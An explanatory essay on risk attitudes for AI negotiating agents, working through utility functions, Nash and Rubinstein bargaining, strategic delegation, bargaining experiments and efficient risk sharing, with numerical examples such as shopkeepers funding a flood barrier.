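# Should AI agents that negotiate together be given different risk attitudes?

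## What is a risk attitude, and where does it enter a negotiation?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation, called its principal, with little supervision. Some of those tasks are negotiations, such as agreeing on a price, dividing a bill, or deciding who pays for something several people need. Negotiations rarely have a certain outcome because an offer may fail or a partner may pay less than expected. An agent's risk attitude is how it trades off a safe result against a gamble that pays more on average.

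For example, six shopkeepers on a riverside street might each use an AI agent to negotiate their share of the cost of a flood barrier. The barrier costs €120,000, and each shopkeeper has €40,000 to spare. If their offers total less than €120,000, nobody builds the barrier, and a flood may wipe out whatever money they kept. The company that supplies the agents has to choose how cautious to make each one. It could make all six alike, or make some cautious and others bold, and the mixture might leave the shopkeepers better or worse off.

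Personal agents already do simpler business than this. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office marketplace, Claude models bargained on behalf of 69 employees without asking them to approve anything, and closed 186 deals for real goods worth just over $4,000 in total. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes assistants, now available to Plus subscribers worldwide, that look for a cheaper internet contract or start a refund request once the user approves.

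### Putting a number on caution

Two people can want the same things, hold the same beliefs and still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are sure of getting one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one, giving up some value on average for certainty.

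The simplest way to measure that difference is a power utility function, u(x) = x^a, where x is an amount of money and u(x) is how much a person values having it. If a is below 1, the curve flattens as it rises, so the first 50 adds more utility than the second 50, and someone who maximises average utility will be risk-averse. If a equals 1, the curve is a straight line and the person is risk-neutral, caring only about the average amount of money. If a is above 1, the curve steepens and the person is risk-seeking.

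Suppose a coin toss pays 100 or nothing. For someone with a = 0.5, its average utility is half of √100, which is 5. A sure 25 has the same utility, because √25 is also 5, so 25 is this person's certainty equivalent for the toss. For a risk-neutral person the certainty equivalent is 50, the toss's average payout, and for someone with a = 2 it is about 71. The person with a = 0.5 would therefore give up as much as 25 of expected gain to avoid the uncertainty.

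Most people are risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave participants a list of ten choices between a safe lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% to 100% down the list. A risk-neutral person takes the safe lottery four times and then switches, while someone with a = 0.5 switches after six. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse. Holt and Laury placed typical risk aversion at 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale that equals 1 − a, so a is typically between 0.5 and 0.7. A person in that range would value the coin toss for 100 at between 25 and 37.

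How cautious a given exponent makes an agent depends on what the designer counts as x. If x is only the money in the current deal, an agent with a = 0.5 values the coin toss at 25. If x is the principal's whole wealth, and the principal already has 1,000, the same agent values the toss at about 49.4, which is barely cautious. Two developers could therefore both set a to 0.5 and build agents that behave quite differently.

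A deeper objection to the formula is that no utility curve, power or otherwise, fits everything people do. The standard counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If they maximize average utility, 0.11 × u(1 million) must exceed 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(0). But most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise, which requires the opposite inequality.

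Partly for this reason, Clatterbuck and colleagues treat risk attitude as a third ingredient, separate from what a person values and what she believes. One theory they discuss, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the value of money unchanged and reduces the weight on better outcomes. For example, a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100 is worth 50 on average. The theory treats the toss as a sure loss of 100 plus a 0.5 chance of gaining 300. If a person's risk weighting squares that chance, reducing it to 0.25, the toss is worth −25 and she declines it. The power function is cruder, but it ranks agents from cautious to bold with one number, and theories of bargaining and risk sharing mostly rest on the curvature of utility. It is good enough for comparing groups of agents, though it doesn't fully describe a human principal.

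### Attitude, perception and exposure

An observer who sees an agent pay for protection can tell that it acted cautiously, but not why. Suppose each shop on the street holds stock worth 100 that a flood would destroy, and a watertight door costing 30 would keep the water out. Dev's agent is risk-neutral and correctly puts the chance of a flood at 20%. Dev would keep 80 on average without a door and 70 for certain with one, so his agent declines. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's agents all buy the door.

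| Principal | Exponent a of the agent | Chance of flood the agent estimates | True chance | Buys the door | Effect on the principal's expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1 | 20% | 20% | no | none |
| Ana | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | yes | −10 |
| Ben | 1 | 40% | 20% | yes | −10 |
| Chloe | 1 | 40% | 40% | yes | +10 |

Ana's agent buys because of its risk attitude. At a = 0.5, an 80% chance of keeping 100 has a certainty equivalent of 64, so the agent prefers the certain 70 it keeps by buying. Ben's agent buys because of its risk perception, the probability it assigns to a loss, which is double the true probability. Chloe's shop is at the low end of the street, and her agent buys because of her risk exposure, the real chance and size of her loss.

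The three purchases look identical but have different consequences and remedies. Chloe is better off on average. Ben has paid 10 too much because of a mistake. Whether Ana has gained depends on whose risk attitude her agent reflects. If she herself has a = 0.5, the door raised her certainty equivalent from 64 to 70, but if she is risk-neutral, it cost her 10 on average. Accurate flood statistics would stop Ben's agent from buying but wouldn't change the other two agents' decisions. Resetting the exponent to 1 would change only the decision of Ana's agent. Chloe will need the door unless the river or the street changes.

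This is why a finding about one of these quantities does not carry over to the others. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) simulates learning agents and separates diversity in how they perceive risk from diversity in how exposed they are to it. In its account, the source of the difference does not affect how the agents act, but it greatly affects what happens to them afterwards. Better information could correct mistaken perceptions, whereas differences in real exposure may leave some agents with no selfish reason to contribute. All the agents have the same logarithmic utility function, so their risk attitude never varies. The simulations therefore do not test the effect of giving agents different degrees of caution, though a designer might assume so from the term "risk diversity".

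With human subjects too, it is easy to mistake a difference in belief for a difference in risk attitude. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) found that more players gave either more or less than an equal share when the game's last round was uncertain. The paper suggests that risk-averse and risk-seeking people may coexist, but it ties this to whether a player planned for a shorter or longer game than average, which could just as well reflect different beliefs about when the game would end. Telling the two apart would take a separate measurement of each player's risk attitude, such as the Holt and Laury list.

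### Three situations with different rules

In two-party bargaining, the parties must agree on how to divide a gain. If a seller would part with a bicycle for anything above 40 and a buyer would pay up to 70, a deal creates a surplus of 30, and the price determines each party's share. If they fail to agree, each gets a disagreement outcome, in which the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money. Risk attitude matters whenever an agent has to choose between the offer on the table and a better one it might not get. Suppose that in a different negotiation an agent can accept a gain of 40 now or hold out for 60, with nothing if the talks collapse. A risk-neutral agent holds out if it puts the chance of success above 67%. A risk-averse agent with a = 0.5 holds out only if it puts the chance above about 82%.

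A risk attitude specifies how large a chance of losing the deal is worth taking for a better price. An instruction to negotiate in a tough style sets the opening bid and perhaps the tone, but it doesn't specify how much risk to take. In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to be friendly and one asked for lowball opening offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices after accounting for the asking prices people had set.

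In the linear public-goods game, each member of a group has some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool and divides it equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. With six players, 40 units each and a doubled pool, each unit paid in returns one third of a unit to every player, so contributing benefits the group at the contributor's expense. If all six give everything, each ends with 80. If one keeps his 40 while the others give everything, he ends with about 107 and they each end with about 67. Chance plays no part in the payoffs, so a player is uncertain only about what the others will do.

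The collective-risk game replaces the shared gain with a shared loss, and *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* explicitly contrasts the two. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game as a model of climate policy, and the shopkeepers' barrier uses their numbers. Six players receive 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund, and nobody gets that money back. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, with probability p all six players lose everything they have left. Milinski's group set p at 90%, 50% or 10%.

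An equal share of the target is 20 units, half of the 40 each player starts with. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2017), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, note that if all players behave alike, the game at p = 90% has two equilibria, or patterns from which no player gains by departing alone. In one, everyone gives nothing, and in the other, everyone gives exactly 20. A single player can't reach the target alone with 40 units, and if everyone else gives 20, a player who gives less makes the group miss it.

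Risk attitude here affects how much a player values an unprotected endowment. When p is 50%, a player who gives nothing in a failing group has an even chance of keeping 40. A risk-neutral player values that chance at 20, the same amount a player keeps after contributing a fair share in a group that reaches the target. A player with a = 0.5 values it at 10.

### Mirrored and assigned attitudes

A designer can choose the agent's exponent in two ways. She can try to discover the shopkeeper's own risk attitude and copy it into the agent, which gives a mirrored attitude. Or she can pick an exponent because she expects the group to do better with it, whatever the shopkeeper's attitude, which gives an assigned attitude.

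Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a similar line between "proxy" agents, which replicate the user's attitude, and "off-the-shelf" tools, whose attitudes the developers fix or tightly limit. The match is not exact, because a developer might limit an off-the-shelf agent to protect its user, or to avoid lawsuits, without considering the other agents in the negotiation. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that the choice of attitude depends on whom an artificial agent stands in for. An agent that stands in for its user should share the caution common in human judgement, or at least let the user set how cautious it is. If the agent stands in for a designer or regulator, its decisions are among many similar ones whose results average out, which Thoma thinks favours risk neutrality.

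People differ in their attitudes to risk, so agents that mirror their principals will usually form a mixed group even if nobody planned it. To make the group uniform, the designer has to override at least one person's attitude. Whether the group is uniform or mixed, someone can be given an agent that is more reckless or more timid than they would choose.

### What counts as doing better

Researchers score negotiations in several ways. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures how often agents close a deal, how many rounds they need, what share of the possible surplus they realise, and how much of that surplus remains after a penalty for delay. The number of deals is the crudest measure because it doesn't reflect the terms. In Project Deal, an agent sold the same seller's broken folding bicycle to the same colleague for $65 in one run of the market and $38 in another, depending on which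 Claude model represented the seller. Each sale counts as one deal, but the lower price shifts $27 from the seller to the buyer.

In games with a target, the usual score is the share of groups that reach it, but this score can also leave out a lot. The table compares three ways for the six shopkeepers to play the collective-risk game when p is 50%.

| Yardstick | All six give 20 | Nobody gives | Three give 40, three give 0 |
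|---|---|---|---|
| Target reached | yes | no | yes |
| Average expected wealth | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average certainty equivalent if every principal has a = 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average certainty equivalent if every principal has a = 2 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Chance of ending with nothing | none | 50% for everyone | certain for the three who gave |
| Gap between richest and poorest | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Expected wealth is the same in all three columns. Certainty equivalents differ, but which column has the highest depends on the principals. They must be calculated with the principals' own exponents, because using an agent's assigned exponent, such as a = 2, would give a good score to a gamble that its cautious owner would have paid to avoid. The chance of a very bad result should have its own line because an average can hide ruin, and equality should have one too. Where players start with different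 amounts, Vicens and colleagues count half of each player's endowment as the fair contribution. All their groups reached the target, but the poorest players gave about 71% of what they had and the richest about 47%.

Any of these measures can mislead if the comparison is unfair. Suppose three agents with a = 0.5 and three with a = 1 build the barrier more often than six agents with a = 1. Variety may have helped, or the mixed group may have been more cautious on average. To isolate the effect of variety, we need a uniform group with the same average attitude. Merhej and colleagues apply this control to risk exposure. They compare a population in which half the agents face a 60% risk and half face a 40% risk with one in which every agent faces a 50% risk.

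Unlike probabilities of loss, risk attitudes have no natural scale on which to average them. If two agents have exponents of 0.5 and 2, their average exponent is 1.25, which is risk-seeking. But their certainty equivalents for the coin toss are 25 and 71, which average about 48. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.94, which is slightly risk-averse. For a 10% chance of 100, their certainty equivalents are 1 and 32, and the average of about 16 corresponds to a risk-seeking exponent of 1.27. An experimenter could therefore make the mixed pair look bolder or more cautious than the uniform pair it is compared with by choosing what to average.

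A result that holds on only one of these scales is weak evidence for mixing risk attitudes. A more reliable test is to run uniform groups across the whole range of exponents and check whether the mixed group beats the best of them. This is also closer to the designer's real choice, since she can give a uniform group any risk attitude, not just the mixed group's average.

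## Does a bolder or a more cautious negotiator get the better deal?

In most theories of bargaining, the bolder party gets the better deal. Suppose two people can share 100 in any way they both accept, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Nearly every split is better for both than no deal. Roth (1986) recounts in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that some economists, from Francis Edgeworth in 1881 onwards, thought theory could not settle which split they would choose. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that depends on how willing each party is to take risks.

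### Nash's division of 100

Nash's solution uses utilities instead of money. Each party's gain from an agreement is its utility under that agreement minus its utility if the parties fail to agree. The solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two gains.

The rule follows from four requirements for a reasonable settlement. No other agreement may be better for both parties. If the situation is the same for both, they must gain the same utility. Removing options the parties would not have chosen must not change the result. The result must not depend on the scale or zero point of either party's utility, because those are arbitrary. Volij and Winter (2002) explain in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* that Nash proved no other rule meets all four.

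Suppose the first party receives x and has the utility x^a, and the second receives 100 − x and has the utility (100 − x)^b. Neither exponent is above 1, and disagreement gives both parties nothing. The product to maximise is then

x^a × (100 − x)^b.

Its logarithm, a ln x + b ln(100 − x), peaks at the same x and is easier to handle. Setting the slope to zero gives

a/x = b/(100 − x), and therefore x = 100a/(a + b).

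The split depends only on the ratio of the two parties' exponents. Two risk-neutral parties (exponent 1) get 50 each, and so do two parties with an exponent of 0.5. But when a risk-neutral party faces an opponent with an exponent of 0.5, the risk-neutral party gets 66.7 and the opponent gets 33.3.

In the earlier bicycle sale, with limits of 40 and 70, agents with the same exponent agree on a price of 55. A neutral seller's agent gets 60 from a buyer's agent with an exponent of 0.5, and if the attitudes are the other way round, the price is 50. In every case the bicycle changes hands and the two gains add up to 30. The difference in attitude moves money from one principal to the other without enlarging the total, so anyone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer a mixed pair. (A mixed pair can do better if the prize itself is uncertain, which is the subject of the next section.)

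How much the cautious agent loses also depends on whether x is the money from the deal, as in the formula, or the principal's whole wealth. If the agent applies its exponent of 0.5 to a starting wealth of 1,000 plus its share of the deal, Nash's solution gives it 49.7 of the 100 against a neutral opponent, compared with 33.3 when x is only the money from the deal. Using whole wealth nearly removes the disadvantage when the deal is small relative to that wealth.

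The limit of 1 on the exponents also matters, because two risk-seeking parties would both rather gamble for the whole 100 than split it. If they can agree on a lottery, Nash's solution is a coin toss for all of it, and Volij and Winter point out that this stays true however much either party likes risk.

### Why caution costs money

Suppose a risk-neutral party and a more cautious one, with an exponent of 0.5, are about to settle at 50 each, and each considers demanding 1 more. The neutral party would accept a risk of about 2% of losing the deal for that extra 1. The cautious party would accept only about 1%, so it gives way. Once the neutral party gets 66.7 and the cautious party 33.3, both would accept a risk of about 1.5%, and neither can push the other to concede more.

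The argument also holds for utility curves other than the power function. The risk a party will accept for a little more money is proportional to the slope of its utility curve divided by its total gain in utility. If the curve bends more, this ratio falls at every share, and the split moves in the opponent's favour. Volij and Winter credit the general result to several authors, including Kannai (1977) and Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981). According to Roth, a very broad class of apparently different bargaining models makes the same prediction.

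Nash's solution for two risk-averse parties is a split that involves no chance, so it is unclear why their attitudes to risk should affect it. Volij and Winter raise this objection and note that the usual answer, that the parties fear talks will fail, refers to probabilities that are not in Nash's model.

One version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers game includes those probabilities. One party proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, there is a fixed chance that the talks end and both get nothing. Otherwise, the party that rejected the split makes the next proposal.

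If the chance of collapse is 10%, a neutral party will accept 90% of what it would demand on its own turn, because waiting gives it a 90% chance of getting that amount. A party with an exponent of 0.5 will accept 81%, the certainty equivalent of the same gamble. If each proposer offers the least the other will accept, the neutral party gets 70.1 when it makes the first offer and 63.1 when its opponent does. With a 1% chance of collapse, the two figures are 67.0 and 66.3. As the chance approaches zero, both approach 66.7, which is Nash's answer. The risk of collapse determines the terms, but neither party actually takes that risk because the first offer is always accepted.

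In Rubinstein's original game, the parties agree because they are impatient rather than because they fear the talks will collapse. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, notes that a change in one player's risk aversion has no effect on the opponent in that game, provided the player's preferences among riskless outcomes stay the same. So if two software agents could exchange offers until they agreed, with no chance of either walking away, they might differ in caution without leaving either principal worse off.

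### When caution helps

In all these examples, failing to agree is the worst outcome. But some deals can turn out worse than no deal, as when a partner in a joint venture loses her stake. Signing is then riskier than refusing, so a cautious party will hold out for better terms. Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that in such cases greater caution can improve a party's position and hurt its opponent.

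Suppose two parties divide 100 lottery tickets. Each party receives either 16 or 4, and each ticket it holds adds 1 percentage point to its chance of receiving 16. If they fail to agree, each gets 5. A neutral party needs 8.3 tickets to be as well off as with no deal, while a cautious party with a utility exponent of 0.5 needs 11.8. Nash's solution gives each party this minimum plus half of the remaining tickets, so the cautious party gets 51.7 and the neutral party 48.3. If each party got 3 instead of 5 without a deal, even receiving 4 would be better than no deal, and the cautious party would get only 47.5 tickets.

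The result can also change if caution takes a different form. Volij and Winter use the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which works like Buchak's risk-weighted theory with a straight-line utility curve, so caution affects only the weight given to better outcomes. Under this theory, Nash's solution for two cautious parties is always an even split, because their level of caution doesn't affect how they value certain money. Two risk-seeking parties again gamble for the whole sum, but the bolder one gets the worse odds. Nash's rule tends to even out gains in utility, and the bolder party gains more from any lottery, so the rule gives the other party a better chance of winning.

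This exception disappears when talks can collapse. Volij and Winter studied the same kind of player in the alternating-offers game with a fixed chance of collapse, and found that caution again reduces a player's share. A player who squares the probability of success behaves in that game exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with an exponent of 0.5. A designer therefore can't rely on the dual theory to protect cautious principals if the other side might walk away.

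Osborne drops a different assumption, that the parties know how cautious their opponents are. In his model, two people can produce a flow of goods until a deadline, but only after agreeing how to share it. Each demands the same share, more than half, and chooses only when to give in. Waiting leaves less time to produce, but the other person may give in first. Members of one population are matched at random with members of another, and neither person in a pair knows the other's risk attitude. Within each population, the more cautious people give in sooner.

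If some members of the second population become more cautious, the bolder members of the first population surprisingly do worse, and the rest do no better. In equilibrium, people who might give in at any of several moments must be indifferent between them, and this depends on how quickly their opponents concede. If both sides demand two thirds, a person with an exponent of 0.5 needs opponents to concede about 21% faster than a risk-neutral person does for waiting to be worthwhile. The first population therefore has to concede sooner to keep the newly cautious people waiting. This gives the bolder members of the second population a reason to hold out longer, which hurts the bold people they meet.

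When members of a single population bargain with one another, the usual result holds, and the bolder ones gain from others' caution. Osborne concludes that boldness can help or hurt, depending on how the negotiation is structured. The surprising case, where caution helps, requires each side to adjust its timing until the other is exactly indifferent. Agents that follow fixed concession rules would not adjust in this way, so this case is a weaker reason to expect caution to help than the possibility that a deal turns out worse than no deal.

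### What happens when people bargain

Roth describes three experiments that he ran with Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker to test both the prediction and its exception. They first measured participants' risk aversion with choices such as $5 for certain or a lottery paying $16 or $4. They then had the more risk-averse participants bargain against the less risk-averse ones over the chance of winning a large prize rather than a small one. Each pair played one game in which the payment for failing to agree was larger than the small prize, which should favour the cautious player, and one in which it was smaller, which should favour the bold player.

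The results supported the prediction, but risk aversion seemed to have a smaller effect than focal points, divisions that stand out to both sides as natural or fair. Even the predicted effect is modest at these stakes. In the ticket example above, which uses the same prizes of 16 and 4, changing the disagreement payment from 3 to 5 moves only about four tickets in a hundred.

Focal points can shift agreements far more than risk attitudes do. In an earlier experiment by Roth and Murnighan, one player could win $20 and the other $5, and they bargained over how to divide the lottery tickets that set their chances of winning. Each player could end with only the prize or nothing, so in theory risk attitude should not matter, and the predicted agreement was equal chances. When the $5 player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two divisions. One gave each player half of the tickets, and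 the other gave the $20 player 20% and the $5 player 80%, which made their expected winnings equal. The two divisions are 30 percentage points apart.

A further experiment suggests that the players' ideas of a fair or credible demand were responsible. The researchers stated the prizes in chips, whose cash value differed between players. Players who knew how many chips were in each other's prizes, but not what those chips were worth, still agreed on roughly equal chances of winning. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) manipulated expectations directly, and bargainers who came to expect different shares obtained different payoffs. To explain why, Roth and Schoumaker imagine someone whose past opponents have always let him take 80%. If everyone knows this, a new opponent who insists on an equal split will probably get nothing, whatever either player's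 attitude to risk.

Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, studied a case in which only one side bears the risk. In their main experiment, 48 students at Maastricht University bargained in pairs over a sum averaging €20. Each pair had four minutes to agree on a fixed payment to one player. The other player, the residual claimant, received whatever was left once the sum became known. An employer who promises a fixed wage before knowing the firm's revenue is in the same position as the residual claimant. In the safest condition the sum was exactly €20, and in the riskiest it was €12 or €28 with equal chances.

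| | Certain €20 | €12 or €28 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixed payment when the pair agreed | €10.16 | €8.80 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.2% | 18.8% |
| Fixed-payment player's average earnings, counting failures as zero | €9.71 | €7.14 |

The researchers also estimated each player's risk aversion on the 1 − a scale described earlier. More cautious players got worse deals in both roles. In the statistical model, a fixed-payment player with an exponent of 0.5 agreed to about €1.00 less than a neutral one, and a residual claimant with the same exponent paid out about €0.50 more than a neutral one. These differences are much smaller than the €3.33 that a player with an exponent of 0.5 would lose, according to Nash's formula, when sharing a certain €20 with a neutral player. When the €20 was certain in the experiment, nearly all agreements were even splits. When the sum was risky, the agreed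 payments were closer to the theory but still averaged less than it predicted.

Residual claimants obtained better terms when they bore more risk. Lucy White's theory of bargaining under risk predicts this, because a person facing an uncertain remainder has more use for each extra euro and is more willing to hold out for it. The theory also predicts, roughly, that a residual claimant benefits from the risk if she is more cautious than the other player. In the experiment, however, the less risk-averse claimants benefited. Risk raised the certainty equivalent of the agreements they reached by an average of €0.63, while the more risk-averse claimants had no significant gain. Embrey and colleagues suggest that the other players, who couldn't see how cautious a claimant was, paid everyone the premium that an average claimant would need. They also found that fixed-payment players, especially the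 more cautious ones, demanded less and conceded more when the sum was risky.

But failed talks cancelled out the average gain. If we count each agreed sum at its average of €20, a pair's combined earnings per negotiation fell from about €19.20 in the safest condition to €16.20 in the riskiest. The residual claimant's average fell from about €9.45 to €9.10. When other residual claimants could choose between two sums to bargain over, they picked the safer one about two thirds of the time.

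Mistaken optimism can also make a cautious bargainer act like a risk-neutral one. Suppose a bargainer who fails to agree will get either 100 or 200, with equal chances. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, calculates that a cautious bargainer with a utility exponent of 0.5 would settle for about 146, while a risk-neutral one would hold out for 150. If the cautious bargainer wrongly believes the chance of getting 200 is 54%, he also holds out for about 150.

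Dickinson therefore measured risk attitude, using lottery choices like Holt and Laury's, and separately asked participants what result they expected from an impasse. The average participant was risk-averse but optimistic, and optimism had the stronger effect. Optimistic bargainers took more aggressive final positions and failed to agree significantly more often. Risk aversion had no statistically significant effect on the rate of failure, though some evidence suggested that it lowered payoffs. A designer whose agent keeps losing deals should therefore check what the agent expects to get if talks fail before making it more cautious.

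### Sending a bolder agent than oneself

If the bolder party gets more, a cautious person might send a bold agent to bargain for her. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing a representative whose preferences differ from your own in order to change how the other side behaves. Suppose two principals, Ana and Ben, both have an exponent of 0.5, and their agents must divide 100. Each principal can send an agent with the same exponent or a risk-neutral one. The table shows how much Ana gets if the agents reach Nash's solution. Ben gets the rest.

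| | Ben's agent has exponent 0.5 | Ben's agent is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent has exponent 0.5 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Ana's agent is neutral | 66.7 | 50 |

The splits are certain, so Ana wants the larger amount, and a neutral agent gets her more whichever agent Ben sends. The same is true for Ben, so both send neutral agents and the split returns to 50/50. Neither has gained anything, but either would get less by switching back to a mirrored agent alone.

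The same reasoning applies if Ben himself is neutral. With mirrored agents, Ana would get 33.3, but she can raise this to 50 by sending a neutral agent. The two agents then have the same risk attitude even though their principals don't. When principals can freely choose their agents, competition can remove a mix of attitudes that a designer had hoped to preserve. In this case, losing that mix doesn't reduce the total, and it protects the more cautious principal.

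Whether Ana gains by sending an agent bolder than neutral, say with an exponent of 2, depends on what the agents may agree to. If lotteries are allowed and Ben's agent is neutral, Nash's solution is a coin toss for the whole 100. Ana's agent prefers that to a sure 50, but Ana values the toss at only 25, so she should send a neutral agent instead. If the agents may agree only on certain splits, the alternating-offers game with a small chance of collapse gives the agent with exponent 2 about 66.7 against a neutral one. Ben then has a reason to send an even bolder agent, and neither has an obvious point to stop. Equal exponents would still produce an even split, but both agents would be willing to take gambles that Ana and Ben would pay to avoid.

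Ana's advantage comes entirely from the other side's response. If Ben's agent can't observe or infer the attitude of Ana's agent, it will make the same offers as before. No agent can then serve Ana better than one that shares her attitude, since any other would sometimes accept an offer she would refuse or refuse one she would accept. Secret boldness therefore gains her nothing unless the other side gradually learns about it from repeated dealings.

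A visibly bold agent can also harm Ana if talks fail. In the earlier choice between 40 now and a chance of 60, a risk-neutral agent takes the gamble if the chance is 70%. The agent has then given up a sure 40 for a gamble that a principal with an exponent of 0.5 values at only 29.4. In Nash's solution such gambles never happen, but in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, nearly one pair in five failed to agree when the sum was at its riskiest. Ana has to weigh the better terms she gets when talks succeed against the extra failures she would not have risked herself.

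The incentive reverses when a deal can turn out worse than no deal. In the ticket example where disagreement pays 5, two neutral agents would take 50 tickets each, but a cautious agent with an exponent of 0.5 would get 51.7 against a neutral one. Even a neutral principal would therefore gain by sending a cautious agent. Her opponent could do the same, which would restore the even split and again make the two agents alike.

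Hidden risk attitudes can also reverse it. Osborne cites earlier work by Kurz, Thomson and Sobel in which people gain by pretending to be less risk-averse than they are. He then extends his own model by having each person first choose one of two opening demands, both above one half. There is no equilibrium in which the cautious all make one demand and the bold all make the other, because the bold would profit by copying the cautious. Opponents would mistake the bold for cautious people and expect them to give in soon. The opponents would also have to concede faster themselves, because truly cautious people would not otherwise keep waiting, and the bold could bear the risk of holding out.

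## Can agents with different risk attitudes create a larger gain to share?

A difference in risk attitude only moves money from one principal to the other when the prize is certain, but it can make the total more valuable when the prize is uncertain. This is because the party that minds risk less can take on more of the risk in return for a payment. Karl Borch developed this idea for insurance companies that insure one another, and in 1968 Robert Wilson applied it to any group that makes a risky decision together and shares the result.

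A division of risk is efficient if no other division would make one party better off without making another worse off. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, showed that a market generally won't reach an efficient division if every participant takes the price of risk as given, so the participants have to negotiate one.

### The price of carrying a risk

The arithmetic is easiest with an exponential utility function, u(x) = −e^(−x/t), instead of the power function. Here t is an amount of money called risk tolerance. According to Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, someone with a risk tolerance of 20 is, roughly, just willing to toss a coin that wins 20 or loses 10. The inverse, 1/t, is the person's absolute risk aversion. With this function it stays constant as wealth changes, so the designer no longer has to decide whether x is the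 money in the deal or the principal's whole fortune.

If a profit follows a normal distribution, its certainty equivalent is its average minus variance/(2t). The risk in a share s of the profit therefore costs the holder s² × variance/(2t). Because the share is squared, holding half of a risk costs a quarter as much as holding all of it.

Suppose Ana and Ben run a festival stall together. Its profit averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so the variance is 400. If both have a risk tolerance of 20 and each takes half the profit, the risk costs each of them 2.5, or 5 in total. If one of them took all the profit, the risk would cost that person 10.

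Now suppose Ana's tolerance is 10 and Ben's is 30. With equal shares, the risk costs Ana 5 and Ben 1.67, a total of 6.67. The total is lowest when a slightly larger share would add the same cost for either of them, which happens when s/10 = (1 − s)/30, where s is Ana's share. This gives Ana 25% of the profit and Ben 75%. Her cost falls to 1.25 and his rises to 3.75, so the total falls to 5. In general, the best shares are proportional to tolerance, and the lowest total cost is the variance divided by twice the sum of the tolerances.

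Ana won't give up half of her average profit for nothing, so Ben also pays her a fixed sum. Compared with an equal split, both gain if the sum is between her minimum of 21.25 and his maximum of 22.92. If he pays 22, her average income falls from 50 to 47, but she no longer bears risk that she would have paid 3.75 to avoid. The range is 1.67 wide, which equals their combined gain from the trade.

Sharing in proportion to tolerance also helps the two agree on which risks to take. Suppose they could run a second stall with the same variance but an average profit of only 7. With equal shares, Ben would accept, but Ana would refuse because her average profit of 3.5 wouldn't cover the 5 that the risk costs her. With shares of 25% for Ana and 75% for Ben, both would gain. In Smith's terms, each partner wants the business to act with a risk tolerance equal to that partner's own tolerance divided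 by their share. That is 20 for Ana and 60 for Ben under the equal split, but 40 for both under the efficient 25/75 split.

### What "the same on average" means

Trade saved the mixed pair 1.67, which was only enough to match the uniform pair. Whether a mixed pair can do better depends on what the comparison holds constant.

| Tolerances | Same average as the uniform pair | Cost with equal shares | Cost with the best shares |
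|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | (uniform pair) | 5 | 5 |
| 10 and 30 | tolerance, t | 6.67 | 5 |
| 13.3 and 40 | risk aversion, 1/t | 5 | 3.75 |

The cost of risk depends only on the parties' average risk aversion when both must take half, but only on their average risk tolerance when they can trade. With trade, a mixed pair therefore has the same cost of risk as a uniform pair with the same average tolerance. The second mixed pair has the same average risk aversion as the uniform pair, but its average tolerance is 26.7 instead of 20, which cuts the cost by a quarter.

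The case for variety still fails when mixed pairs are compared with every possible uniform pair. Two parties with a tolerance of 40 would bear a cost of only 2.5, and two with a tolerance of a million would bear almost none. For people, such figures measure how much they mind the risk. For software agents, a designer can produce them by changing a setting, while the principals mind the risk as much as before.

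### When the agents differ but their principals don't

Suppose Ana and Ben both have a tolerance of 20, but a designer who wants variety gives Ana's agent a tolerance of 10 and Ben's a tolerance of 30. The agents agree on shares of 25% and 75%. Under the assigned tolerances, the risk costs Ana 1.25 and Ben 3.75, which is 1.67 less in total than with an equal split. Under their true tolerances, it costs Ana 0.63 and Ben 5.63, for a total of 6.25, compared with 5 for an equal split.

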